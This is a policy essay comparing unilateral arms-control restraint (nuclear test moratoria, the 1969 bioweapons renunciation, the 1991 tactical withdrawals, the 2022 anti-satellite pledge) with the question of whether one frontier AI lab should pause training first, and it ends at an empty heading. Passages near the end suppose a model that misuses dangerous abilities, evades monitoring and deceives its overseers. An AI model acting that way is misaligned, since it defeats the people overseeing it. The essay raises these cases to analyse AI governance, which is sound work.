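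A tester could hide a much larger explosion by decoupling it, which means setting it off in an underground cavity. According to a 2012 National Academies report, a cavity in hard rock can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so a 300-ton explosion would look like one of 7.5 to 15 tons. But the tester could not be sure how well the cavity would work, and a mistake might expose the test. What the tester could gain also depends on the yield. Explosions below 100 tons are useful mainly for safety work and simple low-yield designs, while those between 100 and 1,000 tons could help improve more advanced designs.

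American officials may have unpublished intelligence, so the weak seismic record does not show that they are wrong. But other governments cannot check the claim, and Trump has made American policy depend on it. That exposes the moratorium to a familiar danger of tit-for-tat, in which one mistaken report of cheating sets off lasting retaliation. Each side has promised to match the other, but neither can see the other's smallest experiments.

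The first moratorium ended when the Soviet Union openly resumed testing. The present halt has lasted ten times as long because the major powers have alternatives to testing, expect others to follow if one of them openly resumes, and can tell when a rival is about to do so. None of these protections works well against a different weakness, the suspicion that a rival is already testing in secret.

### Where the three governments stand in late 2026

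The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion since Trump's announcement. The American nuclear weapons agency reported on 30 September 2026 that it had set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to get better at detecting decoupled tests (NNSA, 2026). It again stated as fact that China had carried out a decoupled test in 2020. Better detection would help settle such disputes, but the agency presented the experiment chiefly as a demonstration of American strength.

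Russia and China both deny testing, Lederer reported in August in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Moscow newspaper Коммерсантъ, puts the number of ratifications of the test ban treaty at 179 and reports that the Russian authorities blame Washington for its failure to enter into force. On 15 November Mikhail Ulyanov, a Russian envoy, said that tests might resume somewhere in the world and that Russia would then respond (Москва 24, *Постпред РФ Ульянов допустил возобновление ядерных испытаний в мире*, 2026). China has urged the United States to renew the five powers' commitment to a moratorium. It has also resumed visible drilling and construction at Lop Nur, its old test site, which could mean that it is preparing for tests or only wants to be ready if others begin.

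Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in a speech on 9 October, *The CTBT at 30* (2026), that no state was openly violating the treaty and that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations. An inspection would be the obvious way to investigate them, but inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. All three governments complain about one another's conduct, yet they are withholding ratifications the treaty needs to enter into force.

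They may be able to arrange something less formal. American officials met Russian and Chinese delegations separately in Geneva in February, according to Newsday. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) recounts an October CNN report that the United States and China had been discussing visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China raised first. *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, adds that the two sides had also talked about visits to test sites, but the discussions were preliminary and Reuters could not confirm them. Arms control groups proposed voluntary measures at the test sites in 2005, but some governments dismissed the idea as premature.

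## Unilateral restraint with other weapons: 1969, 1991 and 2022

Most nuclear tests are easy to detect, which may be why governments have been able to respond to one another's moratoria. Other weapons offer a way to check this, because some are easier to hide than others. A government can hide work on biological weapons almost completely. It can move short-range nuclear weapons in view of satellites without revealing how many it has left. It can't hide destroying a satellite with a missile, because the debris stays in orbit for years. The United States has shown unilateral restraint with each of these weapons, and Moscow responded differently each time.

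### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its biological research to defence. He told the Defense Department to recommend how to dispose of existing stocks. He supported a British draft treaty and hoped other nations would follow, but he did not make the American decision conditional on their doing so.

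The United States gave up little by this decision. Trials on land and at sea had persuaded the army that a large biological attack could work, but it had limited stocks and few means of delivering them. Nixon's science advisers reported that germs acted slowly, were hard to store and had unpredictable effects. The National Security Council judged their value for retaliation "not great", and the United States kept its nuclear and chemical weapons. The United States also had something to gain, since the CIA had warned in 1964 that even many less developed countries could acquire biological or chemical weapons. An aggressive government with a large nuclear arsenal could have made the same announcement, so by Kydd's standard it was weak evidence of good intentions.

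Nixon was also under pressure over the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. A petition signed by 5,000 scientists demanded an end to the use of herbicides and a review of policy on chemical and biological weapons. By renouncing only biological weapons, he could answer some of the criticism without giving up anything his generals were using.

Moscow responded well in public. Soviet diplomats had insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, but in August 1970 American negotiators noticed signs that this position was changing, and by March 1971 Moscow had submitted its own draft of a separate biological ban. The two governments presented identical texts on 5 August 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Bidgood and Revill credit Nixon's announcement with helping to build momentum for it. But both governments also seem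 to have used the talks to advance the nuclear negotiations they cared about more, and Moscow's worsening relations with China may have made it keener on an agreement with Washington.

The Soviet military apparently never believed that the Americans had stopped. Washington seems to have given Moscow no private notice, but afterwards it began destroying stocks and converting facilities in 1971, published more about its research, and invited the Soviet health minister, who accepted, to a converted site. Scholars who later interviewed Sergei Rogov, the head of a Moscow institute that studied the United States, concluded that no American proof would have convinced the Soviet military. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has suggested that the FBI made matters worse by using a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a hidden American programme.

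Even without such reports, the Soviets had some reason for doubt. Visitors to a converted plant could see that it had stopped making weapons, but not what was happening at other plants. A government that destroyed its stock of germs could also grow another from a small sample.

The Soviet Union then signed the convention and secretly expanded its own programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian organisation making drugs and vaccines. Biopreparat and the military laboratories eventually employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom worked on turning anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons.

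The convention made this easier to conceal because it provides for no inspectors. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, but Moscow had a veto there. Satellites could photograph the buildings but not show what went on inside them, and much of the equipment used to make vaccines can also make weapons. The convention also allows defensive research on the same germs. In an annex to the UN study, Christopher Park warns that because of this ambiguity, greater openness may not increase confidence.

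In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found that explanation plausible for years. The West learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the violation in 1992.

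Soviet leaders may have cheated because they thought the Americans were cheating, or because they saw a chance to get ahead. Either way, American restraint contributed to a treaty but did not stop Soviet work on biological weapons. The United States could tolerate the mistake because it had never relied on these weapons to deter an attack. A country that had given up its main deterrent on the same terms would have been in serious danger for nearly two decades without knowing it.

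### The withdrawals of autumn 1991

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev in Crimea and tried to seize power. The coup collapsed within three days, but it left American officials worried about who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Tactical weapons, short-range arms such as nuclear artillery shells and mines, were the hardest to keep secure. The Soviet army had spread thousands of them across republics that might soon be independent, and guarded them less tightly than its long-range missiles.

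A treaty would have taken too long. The two governments had just signed START, which cut long-range weapons, nine years after negotiations began. As commander-in-chief, President Bush could bring weapons home without asking the Senate. He announced his steps on television on 27 September and invited Moscow to take similar ones, but said he would go ahead in any case. Gorbachev replied eight days later.

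| | Bush, 27 September | Gorbachev, 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based tactical weapons | Eliminate all of them | Eliminate artillery shells, mines and warheads for tactical missiles |
| Tactical weapons at sea | Remove from surface ships and attack submarines | Remove from surface ships and multipurpose submarines |
| Long-range forces | Take bombers off alert, along with missiles due for retirement under START | Take bombers and 503 missiles off alert |
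| Cancelled weapons | Two mobile missiles and a short-range missile for bombers | A small mobile missile and a short-range missile for bombers |
| Tactical warheads affected | More than 3,000 to dismantle and 1,000 to store | More than 10,000 to withdraw |

The totals in the last row come from Bunn and Holloway. In the same speech, Gorbachev announced the one-year test halt that Congress later responded to. Bush announced further cuts on 28 January 1992, and Yeltsin, by then in charge in Moscow, announced his own the next day.

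Gorbachev's list matched Bush's so closely, and came so soon after it, that coincidence is unlikely. Some of the withdrawals would have happened anyway, since Moscow was already removing tactical weapons from the outlying republics. But it had long sought limits on naval weapons without success, and its decision to take tactical weapons off its own ships within days of the American announcement looks like reciprocation.

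An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev on the morning of Bush's speech, and Bush telephoned him later that day to explain the plan and hear his reaction. Bush also called Yeltsin and the main NATO allies. In 1998, Bunn and Holloway wrote that they found it hard to believe there had been no earlier consultation. The records Bidgood and Revill cite show only a few hours' notice, less than Gorbachev gave Reagan before the 1985 test halt. The briefing and the call probably helped, but the years of cooperation before them must have mattered more. By September 1991 the two governments had destroyed their intermediate-range missiles, agreed to limit conventional forces in Europe and jointly called for an arms embargo on Iraq.

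The United States sacrificed less than the size of the cuts suggests. In the Los Angeles Times' *Weapons Experts React Favorably*, Richard Perle, a former Reagan official and frequent critic of arms control, described them as the largest unilateral nuclear reduction since 1945. Paul Warnke, President Carter's chief arms negotiator, said they didn't "cost us a damn thing". Soviet battlefield missiles could not reach the United States, and the American navy already wanted to remove nuclear cruise missiles from its surface ships. The defence secretary, Dick Cheney, was less enthusiastic because he thought weapons deployed abroad reassured allies. But Bush also wanted savings to reduce a large budget deficit.

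Many senior Soviet officials doubted that the offer was genuine, according to Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev. The expected savings may have persuaded some of them. A Communist Party defence official estimated that the Soviet steps would save about 11 billion roubles, a large sum for a government in economic crisis. Gorbachev's advisers also considered abolishing the nuclear bomber force, which would have saved more, but the defence minister, a former air force officer, refused.

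Neither side arranged to check what the other did. Corin describes the pledges as non-verifiable, and as politically but not legally binding. Satellites could record some of the movements but could not count warheads in a bunker. Counting launchers would not have helped much either, because a gun that fires nuclear shells can also fire other kinds. A declassified American assessment in the National Security Archive counted every Soviet system capable of a nuclear mission, whether or not a warhead was available for it.

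In November 1991 the CIA estimated that Gorbachev's pledges would eliminate almost 75 per cent of Soviet tactical warheads if he carried them out. According to the Center for History and New Media's introduction to the document, the agency doubted that he could. By 1998, according to Bunn and Holloway, the two countries were reportedly dismantling 1,500 to 2,000 warheads a year, but they had not agreed on how to verify it. American officials later accused Russia of failing to complete its promised cuts, and no outsider knows exactly how many tactical warheads it has kept. On the American side, the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* notes that Bush removed weapons from ships only in "normal circumstances", which implied that they could return in a crisis.

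The exchange worked without verification because neither government needed an exact count. Washington mainly wanted the Soviet weapons out of the republics and under guard, and Moscow wanted that too. If either had feared that a few hundred hidden shells would decide a war, an unverified promise would have been much less useful.

### The pledge on anti-satellite tests

On 15 November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own old satellites with a missile launched from the ground. The collision produced at least 1,500 trackable pieces of debris, each of which could damage other spacecraft. *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (Arms Control Association, 2022) reports that on 18 April 2022 the Biden administration promised not to carry out "destructive, direct-ascent" anti-satellite missile tests and said it wanted to make this an international norm. A direct-ascent missile flies straight up at its target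 instead of first entering orbit.

The pledge covers a narrow activity that the United States had little reason to continue. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) notes that the United States used a missile-defence interceptor to destroy a satellite in 2008, but has not said since the cold war that it intended to field a dedicated anti-satellite weapon. The United States also depends heavily on satellites, so it gains more than most countries from keeping orbits clear. The pledge still allows it to develop anti-satellite missiles and to test them without hitting a satellite.

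A breach would be almost impossible to hide. China's test of January 2007 created more than 3,500 trackable pieces of debris, and over 2,500 of them were still in orbit 18 years later, according to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. Radars and telescopes in several countries follow them, but these instruments can't show whether a state is developing the weapon or has missiles ready to use.

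Canada joined in May 2022, and New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea followed by October. The Secure World Foundation's latest count, apparently from 2025, is 37 countries besides the United States. Support has hardly grown since October 2023, when an industry statement that the Secure World Foundation (2024) published already put the number at 37, including every member of the European Union.

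In December 2022 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution supporting such commitments by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it. Only the United States, Russia, China and India have ever destroyed satellites in these tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022), and the last three have not joined the American commitment. Nearly all the countries that did join therefore gave up tests they had never conducted. Their support may make a future test more embarrassing, but it is not reciprocation by a rival.

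Moscow and Beijing had promoted their own draft treaty against weapons in space. The United States opposed it without offering an alternative, as the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* recounts, and then shifted the discussion from banning weapons to defining responsible behaviour. To Russia and China, the 2022 pledge could easily look like an attempt to ban the kind of test they might still need while leaving American missile defences alone. In the UN study's annex, Tong Zhao offers a different explanation, that Moscow and Beijing now resist any sensible measure more if Washington proposes it. He suggests letting countries outside the rivalry take the lead.

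As far as outsiders can tell, no country has destroyed a satellite with a missile since Russia did in 2021. That is weak evidence that the pledge is working, because such tests are rare. China carried one out in 2007, the United States in 2008 and India in 2019, so a gap of several years is normal.

An earlier Soviet offer had more success. In 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space, and Gorbachev continued the halt and asked the Americans to join. The Reagan administration instead tested a weapon in 1985. Congress then cut off money for tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union also refrained, and kept the restriction in some form until 1995. The Soviet offer worked because Congress controlled the money and was willing to overrule the president. Neither Moscow nor Beijing had a comparable body that could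 respond to the American pledge in 2022.

Military plans are now moving away from restraint. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* discusses reports that China may have a new direct-ascent interceptor. The Stockholm institute SIPRI warns that other countries would see the orbiting layer of Golden Dome, a planned American missile-defence system, as a possible anti-satellite weapon. If they do, the United States could keep its promise about tests and still convince its rivals that it was arming in space.

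### What favours a reply

These cases suggest that how easily restraint can be verified matters less to whether a rival responds than to whether its response can be trusted. Moscow matched the 1991 withdrawals even though neither side could count the other's warheads, but it ignored the anti-satellite pledge even though anyone could check compliance. Moscow also agreed to give up biological weapons, which were the hardest to monitor, and did not keep its promise.

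Bidgood and Revill compared the steps of 1969 and 1991 with Gorbachev's 1985 test halt. Based on that comparison, they advise acting when both sides are at similar stages of modernisation, taking steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, and giving private notice first. They also recommend building on recent agreements, stating exactly what the step covers, and showing publicly that the initiator has kept its promise, even if the rival doesn't believe it.

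They warn that three American and Soviet examples limit how far anyone can generalise, and offer their findings as hypotheses. The main difficulty is that almost everything favoured a reply in 1991. Relations were good, both countries had largely finished modernising their forces, both needed to save money, and the two leaders knew each other. Most of these conditions were missing in 1985, so comparing the two years can't show which of them made the difference.

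The advice about modernisation fits both cases, but Bidgood and Revill say it is unclear how far the state of weapons programmes influenced the 1991 exchange. The argument for steps that require sacrifice rests more on Kydd's theory than on these examples. Gorbachev accepted a real military disadvantage in 1985 and got no matching halt, while Bush gave up weapons that his navy and many of his advisers no longer wanted and got a response in eight days. However, Bush's cuts were very large, and thousands of dismantled warheads would have been difficult to rebuild.

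Private notice has better support from a wider set of cases. Bunn and Holloway believe that secret talks preceded all the successful conditional steps that Washington and Moscow took in the 1960s after the Cuban missile crisis. But governments already on good terms find it easier to talk in secret, so the talks may partly reflect trust rather than create it.

A dispute over the facts undermined a more recent Russian offer from the start. In February 2019, just after Washington announced it was leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, Russia said it would not deploy missiles of the ranges the treaty covered unless American ones appeared in the same regions. NATO governments gave the offer little credit because they believed Russia had already deployed such a missile. Russian officials had put the missile on display that January, but observers could not tell how far it could fly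 by looking at it on the ground. Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025. Dmitry Stefanovich, another contributor to the UN study, argues that the moratorium still slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat, though he acknowledges the counter-argument that Russia may just have been unable to build more of the missiles.

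## The argument over whether one AI lab should pause first

Frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, face a choice like Eisenhower's and Gorbachev's. To make a better model, a lab trains it for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. A lab that paused would stop such training for a time but keep selling its existing models, much as a state under a test moratorium keeps its warheads. Pacing, a milder step, would slow improvement without stopping it. People who favour either step fear that labs are making models more powerful faster than researchers are learning to control them.

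In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all labs to halt their most advanced training for six months. Its backers included Elon Musk, who owns the lab xAI (Dawn, 2026). In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) notes that tens of thousands of people signed but no lab paused, which he attributes to each lab's doubt that others would follow. But the letter asked all labs to stop together, and no lab offered to go first, so its failure is weak evidence about what would happen if one lab paused alone.

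### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, once seemed to have promised to pause alone if it had to. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 consisted largely of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would put stricter safeguards in place before going further. If those safeguards weren't ready, it would have to stop. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund quote the company's description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

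A footnote allowed exceptions. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version, from October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The promise was always conditional, though many readers took it as binding.

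On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the implied promise to pause. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular public reports on risk, but it moved the most demanding measures to the industry list, saying it could not commit to following them alone. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

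Anthropic still promised to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it must then contain the risk at least as well. The first promise ends when Anthropic loses its lead, so a lab that meant to race could make it too, which makes it weak evidence of restraint. It could still do some good, since a lab with a clear lead risks the least by waiting. Anthropic had issued three further versions of the policy by 26 May.

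An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company's announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026), gave more specific reasons: its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards that the old policy seemed to require for later models. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model was not currently achievable, and would probably need help from national security agencies.

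Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, made the fullest case against committing to a lone pause, writing in a personal capacity. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes a wide "grey zone" in which a lab can no longer show that its model is safe but cannot convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic had been in this zone since May 2025, when it tightened safeguards against biological and chemical misuse because it could not rule out the danger. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected that a lab that paused in the grey zone would appear to be raising a false alarm, while its rivals would be encouraged and would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit.

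Karnofsky also thought the old promise distorted the company's judgment, because staff would be under pressure to find that a model had not crossed a threshold if admitting that it had would force Anthropic to stop. He did not think they had made unreasonable calls, but said he had felt the pressure. Nuclear moratoria did not have this problem, since a halt like Eisenhower's did not depend on American scientists reporting that their own warheads had become too dangerous.

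Karnofsky rejected the usual description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. He believed some companies not far behind the leaders would see a lone pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. A rival in a prisoner's dilemma would also see an opportunity, but would still prefer everyone stopping to everyone racing. If Karnofsky meant that these companies would rather race than have everyone stop, he was describing deadlock, the Reagan administration's position in 1985, and no gesture of restraint would change their minds. He added that the leader in a race can most credibly offer a draw, so a lab that fell behind by pausing would also lose influence over any later agreement.

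He thought it could be right for one lab to pause alone in some future circumstances, but that these depended too much on the political climate and the available evidence for anyone to write them into a commitment in advance.

Williams and Freund were at first unhappy that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. They thought a pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the risks seriously, and might have prompted others to act, whereas a report that admits high risk and justifies going ahead would not get the same reaction. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would actually stop, and decided that openly dropping the promise was better than keeping one it would not honour.

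Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and another said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. Whoever is right, the dispute makes Anthropic's future promises less persuasive, so a rival would now have reason to wait for a visible halt before trusting the company.

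### The June paper and OpenAI's answer

Anthropic returned to the subject on 4 June 2026 with *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, and Jack Clark, one of its founders. In May, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its systems. Favaro and Clark saw a trend towards recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help. They feared that small flaws in today's models could compound from one generation to the next until people lost control.

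They wanted the world to be able to slow or pause, but not through one lab acting alone. A lone pause, they wrote, "is achievable immediately, but accomplishes much less", because it would change which lab was in front without starting the wider deliberation they thought was missing. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check the others. It would also need rules on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. They expected that Anthropic would slow or pause if the means of checking existed and other labs at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

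This is conditional reciprocity, like the American law of 1992 that would have ended testing unless another state tested. Anthropic's version is weaker because the company says only what it expects to do, and the systems it would rely on do not yet exist. If every lab made the same pledge, all of them could keep it without ever stopping. Anthropic has put on record that it prefers joint restraint to racing, as a player in an assurance game would, but a company that preferred to race could say the same.

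"Accomplishes much less" also compares a lone pause with a coordinated one, which was not available. In the summer of 2026, a lab could pause alone or keep training. Favaro and Clark address that choice when they warn that a slowdown might let the least cautious developers catch up and leave everyone less safe. Their case against going first therefore depends mainly on how quickly rivals would catch up and how much worse they would behave, and the paper does not estimate either.

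Clark told CNN that his situation was like driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake, and he pointed to the limits that rival states had placed on nuclear weapons (Quartz, 2026). Some of those limits followed a halt by one side. But no rival matched Gorbachev's first halt, which was longer and required more sacrifice, so the nuclear record doesn't settle whether one AI lab should pause first.

OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, said that governments should decide. In the same week, it published a plan for federal regulation, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The plan's summary, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), calls for a national framework that builds on state laws and for a stronger federal body to test advanced models. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026) quotes OpenAI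 as saying that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group". In *Built for broad benefit*, also from June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favoured an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when needed.

This is a good argument against letting a company set the pace for everyone else, but a much weaker one against a lone pause, because a company needs no public authority to stop its own work. OpenAI's position also leaves open what a lab should do until governments decide. That same week, according to Dawn, an American executive order asked but did not require labs to submit their most capable models for government cybersecurity tests.

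By the summer, hardly anyone running a leading lab argued for pausing first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the head of Google DeepMind had both said that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down alone, according to Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that even the lab employees who signed a July letter in favour of slowing down conceded that a lab could not do so alone.

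Some critics see no need for any pause. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputes that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If that is right, a lab that paused would give up its position without any benefit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* takes the danger more seriously but describes Anthropic's proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control.

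### The case for going first

Most people who want Anthropic to pause alone have a short, public pause in mind. In one proposal, the company would stop improving its models for three months, put all its resources into safety research, let outsiders check that it had stopped, and ask the other labs to join. Supporters think the companies further behind could not catch up significantly in three months.

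Supporters of a unilateral pause think a lab's warnings would be harder to dismiss if it gave up revenue and risked its lead. Labs have talked about danger for years while building larger models, which has given politicians and the public an excuse to treat the talk as marketing. Supporters point to the spring of 2026, when Anthropic held back general release of Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, and first used it to help defenders. The head of Germany's cybersecurity agency responded by calling for a German AI safety institute. Supporters think the decision to withhold the model caused as much of the alarm as its abilities did, but that is hard to establish because both became public together.

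A pause might also make it easier for rivals to justify slowing down. At present, an executive who privately wants to do so can defend continuing by telling the board that nobody else is stopping. Once the leader has stopped, that is no longer true, and the executive's earlier statements in favour of a slower pace become awkward, because employees and journalists would bring them up.

Supporters of a pause also question whether the world is safer with a careful lab in front. They argue that if making powerful AI safe is fairly easy, whichever company leads will probably manage it, since no company wants to lose control of its own systems, and that if it is very hard, even a careful leader will fail. This argument leaves out the cases in between, where a few months of extra effort by a competent team would determine whether the AI is safe. Anthropic's strategy depends on those cases, so the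 company would need some reason to think they are likely.

Political will can also change. One commenter on Karnofsky's post complained that Anthropic treats the lack of political will as outside its control, when its leaders could help create that will by saying plainly that a pause is possible and desirable. Williams and Freund argue more mildly that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. But a lab can do that without pausing, and it would be odd to take the step that requires the greater sacrifice first.

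### A pause without published evidence

In a fictional news report from the spring of 2026, some supporters of a pause imagine that Anthropic stops training new models and says only that its safety techniques are "not yet adequate for models at this capability level". AI-related shares lose more than $800 billion in two days. Five governments call for emergency talks, China expresses concern, and members of Congress who had laughed at the idea of a moratorium start to take it seriously. Rival labs praise the decision but keep training and try to hire Anthropic's staff.

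The most damaging reply was that nobody would react this way to such a vague statement. The critic argued that if people read about the pause and have to ask why it happened, it has failed. He or she compared it to OpenAI's board dismissing Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid". The board gave no details and had to take him back within days. Anthropic itself has said since 2023 that if large models prove very dangerous, it must produce compelling evidence. The story's author answered that the story was meant to show that a pause would have large effects, whatever form it took, but conceded that the governments in it responded implausibly fast.

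Another critic described a pause that might work. In this scenario, Anthropic finds that its best model has dangerous abilities, tends to misuse them and can evade monitoring, so three separate reasons for thinking it safe have failed together. The company has a two-month lead, and its policy requires it to delay. It spends weeks trying every remedy it can think of. With about a month of its lead left, it decides to pause indefinitely and announce this immediately, to put as much pressure as possible on its competitors. It learns privately that other labs have seen similar behaviour, reviews its evidence with outside evaluators, and presents its findings to those labs. Its chief executive then asks Congress to make every company stop. The evidence is more persuasive than the pause itself, which mainly shows that the company believes the evidence.

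Kydd's theory of reassurance helps explain why the evidence matters so much. In his model, the rival is unsure what the other side intends, and a sacrifice can show it. A lab that pauses because it believes AI is dangerous is also making a claim about the technology. Its sacrifice can show that it is sincere but not that it is right, so a rival that trusts Anthropic completely may still think its own AI is safe. Gorbachev did not face this problem, because Reagan already believed that nuclear weapons were dangerous.

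This gives Karnofsky's grey zone more weight than his worries about competitors. A lab that waits for conclusive evidence may wait until it is too late, and one that pauses earlier will have less evidence to show. The zone is probably wider for some dangers than for others. A biological risk may take months of laboratory trials to establish. It is easier to demonstrate that a model disobeys instructions or deceives its overseers, though sceptics can dispute what the examples mean.

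One proposal is a system that would let labs find out whether rivals would follow before any of them pauses. Each chief executive could privately register that they were worried enough to discuss a pause, but not enough to pause alone. The system would reveal this only if at least one other chief executive had registered the same thing. It would serve much the same purpose as the private soundings that preceded the successful American and Soviet steps of the 1960s, and it would spare each lab the embarrassment of asking and being refused.

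### Five rivals instead of one

In most of the nuclear cases, the initiator was trying to influence one main rival. An AI lab has several, which makes a complete halt harder to achieve. Suppose that five rivals matter and each has an 80 per cent chance of following, independently of the others. The chance that all five follow is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of a complete halt, each rival would have to be about 96 per cent likely to follow.

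The rivals would not decide independently. They would see the same evidence, read the same newspapers and, in several cases, answer to the same government. One lab's decision to stop would also make it easier for the next to stop. If these influences made the labs always act together, all five would follow 80 per cent of the time.

But each lab that stops also makes holding out more profitable, because the last company still training could take the lead and many of the others' customers. In the extreme case, exactly one of the five rivals always holds out, and each is equally likely to be the one. Each lab would still follow 80 per cent of the time, but the five would never all follow. So if each lab has an 80 per cent chance of following, the chance of a complete halt could be anywhere from zero to 80 per cent, and nobody has the data to say where in that range it lies.

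A pause may hold without every lab taking part. The first nuclear moratorium survived four French tests because France was too far behind to threaten either superpower, and a weak AI lab could likewise continue for a while without forcing the others to resume. However, France was not about to overtake the United States, while Karnofsky thinks some of the AI companies he worries about are not far from the frontier.

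### Checking that training has stopped

AI has no equivalent of the seismographs that detect underground tests. Favaro and Clark say that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. They add that even detecting a run, a lower standard than verifying a halt, is harder than detection is for other technologies. A large data centre is easy to find, but training is hard to detect because the same chips can also be used to answer customers' questions. Inspectors can physically examine a nuclear enrichment plant, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out, whereas outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre.

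A lab that paused first could show that it had stopped by letting outsiders examine its computing records and talk to its staff. This would not help it check rivals that said they had paused too, unless they also gave outsiders similar access.

It is unclear what even an honest pause covers. A lab could stop its largest training runs and still look for better training methods, run small experiments, or use its current model to write software for the next one. Soviet engineers similarly prepared a large test series before September 1961 without breaking any promise. A lab that wants others to copy its pause would have to say which of these activities it was giving up, and the more it gave up, the harder the pause would be to check.

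The 1991 withdrawals worked without good verification because a few hidden shells would not have changed much. Favaro and Clark believe that a developer who trains secretly while others pause could take the lead, so a single undetected violation could defeat the purpose of the pause.

### Money and a lead measured in months

A state that stops testing keeps the nuclear deterrent that Osgood considered essential for anyone taking a first step. An AI lab has no protection as durable, because it starts to lose customers when a competitor releases better models, and its lead may be only a few months. If a rival is two months behind and keeps up its pace, a leader that pauses for three months will resume one month behind.

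It could be worse than that if AI is already speeding up AI research. According to the June paper, the length of software tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling about every four months. A rival that used its improved models to build better ones might gain more from three months than the leader had lost. Supporters and opponents of a lone pause disagree largely about whether a lab could recover from a failed attempt. In the earlier game model, going first was a reasonable gamble only if recovery was possible.

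Investors would also make it harder for one lab to pause. Anthropic raised $65 billion in late May at a valuation of $965 billion, Quartz reported, and filed confidentially to sell shares to the public a few days later. OpenAI soon filed too. A company that paused while going public would be asking people to invest in its future growth while it suspended the work meant to produce it. Supporters of a pause reply that Anthropic's refusal to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons seemed to help its reputation more than it hurt its sales. But Anthropic could keep improving Claude throughout that dispute, and customers had no reason to expect a worse product.

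The loss of income could also damage safety research, which needs expensive computing. Research on existing models costs much less than training new ones, so a short pause probably would not stop it, though a long one might. The American weapons laboratories accepted an end to testing after the government agreed to keep their funding at about the same level, but no one has made an AI lab a similar offer.

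### What competition law allows

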